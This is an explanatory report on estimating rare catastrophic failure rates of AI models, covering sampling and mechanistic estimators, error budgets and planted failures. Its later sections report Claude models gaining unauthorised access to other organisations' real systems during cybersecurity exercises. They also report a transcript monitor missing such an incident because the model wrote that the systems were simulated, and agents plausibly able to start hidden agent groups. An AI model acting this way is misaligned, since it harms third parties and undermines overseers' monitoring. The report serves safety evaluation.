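| Importance sampling, whole inputs, α = 1.5 | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| GA-AMLS, α = 2 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD, α = 2 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |

With equal penalties, GA-AMLS beats QLD clearly in two models and narrowly in the third, the two-layer model. The margin there is narrow because of the hexadecimal inputs. Without them, the averages would be about 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. Both methods now beat importance sampling, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's ranking. The ranking changed mainly because zeros now count in full, though Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate.

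At α = 2, QLD has the lowest loss, because most of its errors are overestimates, which are penalized less, and GA-AMLS has some very large underestimates. QLD's loss was around 5 for most input sources, the same as for a single estimate about 400 times too high. A developer mainly worried about underestimates may accept that. But QLD's estimates are not upper bounds, even though they have usually been too high. And if the company's limit were 1 in 100,000, a 400-fold overestimate would lead it to reject any agent whose true rate was above about 1 in 40 million.

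Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. Since this choice can reverse the ranking of methods, a company should make it before seeing the results. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the typical error in its estimated probability is 48 percent. When the researchers removed the targets with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every model at α = 1.5, though it still did when rarer targets were given more weight.

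### Estimates without samples

Both activation methods begin by running the model on tens of thousands of inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't run the model on any inputs. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each result. The weights are random and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

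The method describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates exactly how multiplying by the weights changes them. It approximates each nonlinear activation function with a polynomial and drops cumulants above a chosen order K. The first cumulant at the last layer is the estimated average output.

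For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, the paper proves that its method reaches a small typical error ε in computing time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε to shrink at least as fast as 1/n. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

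The researchers replaced the last nonlinear function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. Direct sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that accuracy. The method outperformed the alternatives at probabilities down to about 1 in 57 million.

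This is strong evidence that a calculation can beat sampling on rare events, but only for untrained networks. Training creates structure that random weights lack, such as a trigger for 2032. An estimator that works layer by layer can also lose track of structure. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, but an estimator that can't track the calculation treats them as two independent coin flips and gives an output of 1 a probability of one half.

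### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that such gaps can always be closed. According to its matching sampling principle, any average that a tester can estimate by sampling also has a "mechanistic" estimate that is at least as accurate for the same computing time. In the formal version, sampling with 1/ε² runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The mechanistic estimator must match this error in the same time, up to a constant factor, using the weights and an explanation of their structure that is not much longer than the weights themselves. The explanation is a string that an algorithm uses, and people may not be able to understand it.

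"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Roughly, it means that the estimate must not depend on assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The principle also requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, because an explanation for a single question could just contain the answer.

Hilton argues that sampling is a blind search, and that an estimator that uses a network's structure should do at least as well. But the explanation of that structure is hard to find. A hidden trigger may be impossible to detect efficiently unless somebody points it out, and developers can't count on a dangerous model to do so. The group therefore hopes to build the explanation during training, as the structure forms, using about as much compute as the training itself.

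Support for this approach so far comes from problems without learned structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several such problems, including random logic formulas. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, says that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator must identify and use structure.

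### When the failure needs a judge

All these methods require a formal rule for deciding whether an output is a failure, such as "the target token has the highest logit." A description like "the agent permanently lost a customer's data" is not formal enough. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model as the judge. For example, code could count as buggy if GPT-4 answers "YES" when asked whether it contains bugs. The tester then treats the model and the judge as one large network and estimates how often it outputs "YES."

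That gives the flagged rate, which includes all of the judge's errors. With the database judge, even a perfect calculation would return about a hundred times the true rate. False alarms also weaken the Alignment Research Center's plan to identify deceptive models by their higher rates. The group acknowledges that the plan fails if harmless actions that fool the judge are more common than a deceptive model's slips.

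Correcting the judge's errors is harder here than with sampling, because the calculation may produce no examples to check. After importance sampling, people can read the flagged runs and discard the false alarms. With a model's internals, engineers might estimate that the judge would flag 1 task in 10 million without identifying any such task. They could examine the internal conditions behind the estimate, but they would have to decide from those alone whether the harm was real.

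The input distribution also needs a formal description, but the company has only a log of past requests. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model that generates inputs. The Alignment Research Center's overview says it is acceptable to learn this distribution from samples, because training may have shaped the tested model to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has shaped customers' requests that way. The overview also says the center has spent very little time on this problem.

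### The distance to current models

The largest transformer in these experiments has four layers, and the failure is a single token that follows a few dozen mostly random ones. A 200-step database task can involve many thousands of tokens, most of them chosen partly at random, and the estimate would also have to cover replies from live software. Hilton agrees that handling all of this sounds "scarily ambitious". Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale, and that their estimates are not certified bounds. They recommend combining the estimates with tests on real inputs.

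## Testing the estimate before a release rests on it

Suppose a company estimates that its chatbot fails catastrophically in 2 of every million conversations. The estimate depends on a sampling method, a judge, a set of inputs and perhaps a fitted curve, and an error in any of them can change it without making it look wrong. The company can catch some of these errors by using the same pipeline to predict rates that it can check.

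### Checks with a known answer

The easiest check is to predict the rate of a milder failure that is common enough to count. The database company could use cases where engineers restored the lost data within an hour, which we will assume occur in 1 task in 1,000. The prediction should be as hard to make as the real one. If the company plans to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 30,000 runs, it expects 0.3 failures in those runs. It should therefore give the pipeline only 300 runs for the milder failure, where it also expects 0.3 failures. It should write down the prediction and then count the milder losses in its 300,000 tasks.

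The company can repeat this test for losses that took a day to restore, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, using 3,000 runs. If the true rate is 1.2 times the prediction for the first kind of loss and three times the prediction for the second, the error is growing with severity. The company should then allow for more than a threefold error on permanent losses.

A catastrophic failure may have a different cause from a mild one, so the next check is to plant a catastrophic failure and see whether the pipeline finds it. An engineer alters a copy of the agent so that it deletes a test database whenever a task mentions a file format that appears in 20 of every million logged tasks. The people running the pipeline don't know the trigger. They should report about 20 more failures per million tasks for this copy than for the original. If they report only 2 more, the pipeline finds the failure but underestimates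 its rate tenfold. If they find nothing, the engineer can give the copy one such task to learn whether the judge or the sampling missed the failure. If they find all ten of ten planted failures, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the pipeline finds at least 74 percent of failures like the planted ones, but engineers can only plant failures they have thought of.

Known incidents can take the place of planted ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added new safeguards, and then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, OpenAI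 had used insights from those failures to build the safeguards, so they may catch a smaller share of failures that nobody has seen.

### A second judge and a second method

A second judge can reveal some of the failures the first one misses. Suppose people confirm 12 failures among the first judge's flags and 10 among the second's, with 8 on both lists. The first judge found 8 of the second's 10, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.8. If the judges miss failures independently, the total is about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

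The calculation underestimates the total if both judges miss the same failures, so the second judge should use different evidence, such as the count of database records.

The company can also compare two estimation methods that rely on different assumptions. Importance sampling can miss a whole kind of failure, whereas extrapolation from near misses depends on the shape of a curve. If the first method gives 2 failures per million conversations and the second gives 200, averaging them would hide the disagreement. Testing 30,000 random conversations can help decide between them, since it should produce about 6 failures at the higher rate and almost certainly none at the lower one. Agreement between the methods is reassuring about the sampling and the curve, but both may have used the same logs and judge, and so share any errors in those.

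### Choosing the analysis in advance

A tester who can choose between two failure thresholds, three judge prompts and two curves has 12 possible analyses, all of which may be defensible. If their estimates have independent errors, typically of a factor of two, the lowest of the 12 will be about three times too low. Real analyses share data, so the bias is usually smaller, but choosing the lowest estimate always biases the result towards release.

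Before it sees any results, the company should write down the definition of failure, the judge, the method and the highest failure rate it will accept. It should also decide what to do if a check fails. For example, if engineers repair the pipeline after it misses a planted failure, they need to plant a new one to test the repair.

### An error budget

An error budget lists how much each known source of error could change the estimate. Suppose people have confirmed every flag behind the chatbot's 2 failures per million, so none are false alarms. The company then corrects for the judge's sensitivity of 0.8 and allows for a twofold sampling error and a tenfold error from test inputs that differ from real use. The last column assumes 100 million conversations a day.

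| Step | Failures per million conversations | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flags | 2 | 200 |
| After dividing by a sensitivity of 0.8 | 2.5 | 250 |
| With a twofold sampling error | 5 | 500 |
| With a tenfold input error as well | 50 | 5,000 |

The company should expect 250 failures a day and be prepared for 5,000. Most of that range comes from the test inputs, which may differ enough from real use to put the estimate off by a factor of 10. Quadrupling the number of test conversations would reduce the sampling error from a factor of 2 to about 1.4, which would lower the upper end only to 3,500 failures a day. Keeping the same number of conversations but using more realistic inputs would lower it to 1,500, if those inputs reduced the tenfold error to threefold.

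Multiplying the two factors assumes that both errors are as large as the company allows for. Suppose instead that the errors are independent, that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that each has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its factor. The combined factor is then about 11 instead of 20, and the upper end is 28 per million. But the tenfold factor is usually a judgement, and it may be too small. OpenAI's worst replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21.

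The sensitivity is also uncertain. If it comes from catching 8 failures out of 10, it could be as low as 0.49 at 95 percent confidence, which would raise the upper end to about 81 per million.

### Comparing the forecast with the first day of use

The company can test the whole budget by releasing the chatbot to 1 percent of its traffic for a day, which gives it a million conversations. It should expect 2.5 failures, of which the judge should flag 2. If the judge flags nothing, the 95 percent upper bound is 3/0.8, or about 3.7 per million, far below the 50 per million the company had to allow for. If people confirm 12 flagged failures, the best estimate is 15 per million. That is within the budget but six times the forecast, so the company should find out why before it expands the release.

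For this comparison to work, failure must be defined the same way before and after the release. People should also read some of the unflagged conversations to look for missed failures. Detecting harm that takes weeks to appear requires a longer wait. At the upper end of the budget, the trial itself would produce about 50 catastrophic failures in its million conversations.

A developer can make an earlier comparison using data from its own staff's use of the model. OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it outside isolated research systems and another before its public release. For its most capable models, OpenAI also reviews the alerts from staff use before the public release. Staff may use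 a model quite differently from the public, so a low failure rate among them still needs to be corrected for the difference in inputs.

### Why an unforeseen failure does not fit in the budget

The budget multiplies the rate of known failures by factors for known errors. A new kind of failure adds to that rate:

p = p_known + p_new

Suppose known failures occur 2.5 times per million conversations and an unforeseen kind occurs 100 times per million. The company would have had to multiply the known rate by 41 to cover both. If the known rate had been 0.25, it would have had to multiply by 401, and if the known rate had been zero, no factor would have been large enough. There is no right factor to choose, because the rate of the unforeseen failure does not depend on the rate of the known ones.

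The company can instead add a limit from an open-ended audit, in which reviewers look for any kind of misconduct. OpenAI designed its audit of replayed conversations to detect new misbehaviour that occurs at least once in 35,000 conversations, or about 29 times per million. Adding 29 to the budget raises the upper end from 50 to 79 per million. The limit covers only failures that occur in the audited conversations and that reviewers would recognise.

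An unnoticed fault in a safeguard has a similar effect. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a budget assumes that a classifier stops 98 percent of harmful answers but the classifier isn't running, the actual rate is 50 times the budgeted rate. The company could add a factor for outages, but only after somebody has thought of that possibility.

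### Four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations

In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. Four of the runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same target.

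Anthropic had no warning of misconduct this severe from its pre-release audits. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no intended solution within its permitted scope. An error budget based on those audits would have omitted such misconduct.

Counting the incidents afterwards was also difficult. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, staff found another set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. It contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found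 the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

These figures allow several very different rates:

| Denominator | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts in the wide scan | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,000 transcripts in the first scan | 6 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Runs with accidental internet access and no way to finish the task as intended | 7 | Unknown |

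The first two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. The wide scan included training tasks and evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, as well as logs from subagents (helpers that a model starts for part of a task). In many of these transcripts, the model had no chance to do the same thing. The first scan was closer to the relevant situations but is known to be incomplete. The third denominator would be the most useful for predicting what happens when another exercise has the same fault, but somebody would have to count the faulty exercises in which the model behaved well.

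The safest statement is that Anthropic found four incidents, in seven runs, among 481 million transcripts of mostly internal work. Four is a lower limit on the number of incidents, and setting an upper limit would require knowing the scan's sensitivity. The scan found all four known incidents again, but they were not a random sample of all incidents, because Anthropic had already found them by other means before the wide scan. If they had been a random sample, the result would put the scan's sensitivity above 47 percent. None of these rates applies to customers, who mostly do not ask Claude to attack anything and who use it with safeguards.

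### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with similar conditions and also tested newer models on it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Sampling error is only a few percentage points, so Mythos 5 clearly did worse than the other two in this test.

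The absolute rates are much harder to interpret. An auditor model ran the exercise and tried to provoke misconduct, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. In every harmful run, the tested model had concluded that the situation was at least partly fake, which was true. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a language model grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

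Another of its simulations, based on an incident at OpenAI, included a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, which is close to a planted failure. That model carried out the simulated attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. Because the simulation can reveal a model inclined to attack, the absence of attacks by the ordinary models is more informative, although it does not rule out a low rate.

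### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the real systems were simulated, and the monitor judged the actions as if this were true. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

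Removing the reasoning does not always help. In the incident with an internal research model, the same monitor flagged the model only when it could read the reasoning, where the model had written that it had caused harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, but either version alone would have missed one. If a company measures sensitivity on planted failures in which the model openly admits what it is doing, the figure may be much too high for a model that explains its conduct away.

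Anthropic reports the share of actions flagged, but an error budget requires the share of harmful runs in which someone intervenes. Flagging half the actions in a harmful run that lasts many hours is enough to catch it if someone looks at the flags in time.

### How developers and assessors state the risk

Developers and assessors mostly describe the likelihood of a catastrophe in words. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers whether its model Claude Mythos Preview would attempt a seriously harmful action inside an organisation, and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It concludes that overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". If Anthropic put numbers on both parts, a reader could multiply them. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attempt and a 1 in 100 chance of it succeeding would give an overall chance of 1 in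 100,000. Anthropic does not give such numbers, and it says it has not measured how well one of its main checks on training tasks works. It is more precise about the size of the harm, giving the example of an increase of at least 50 percent in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the change reflects greater uncertainty. An error budget would show this by raising the upper end of the estimated range, perhaps with the same best estimate, but a one-word rating cannot show which of the two has changed.

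Readers also can't tell how far apart the ratings are. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5, where it had written "low" instead of the "very low" used in the body. Without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the mistake overstated the risk by a factor of two or a hundred.

Outsiders can still judge whether the evidence supports a stated level of risk. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

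METR's own Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, also states its conclusion in words rather than numbers. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. This describes what the agents could have done but doesn't estimate how often they would do it.

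METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports and 3 from OpenAI's. This difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how often its models misbehave, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Testers can use the catalogue to choose which kinds of failure to plant in a test, but they cannot calculate a failure rate from it because it does not give the total number of agent runs.

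OpenAI is working towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case can contain both an error budget and an argument about failures that no budget covers. That argument has to state its reasons, so readers can challenge it in a way they can't challenge the word "low".

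Someone outside the company has to be able to check those reasons. METR has access to transcripts and staff for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors with this kind of access could plant failures that the developer's own testers do not know about.
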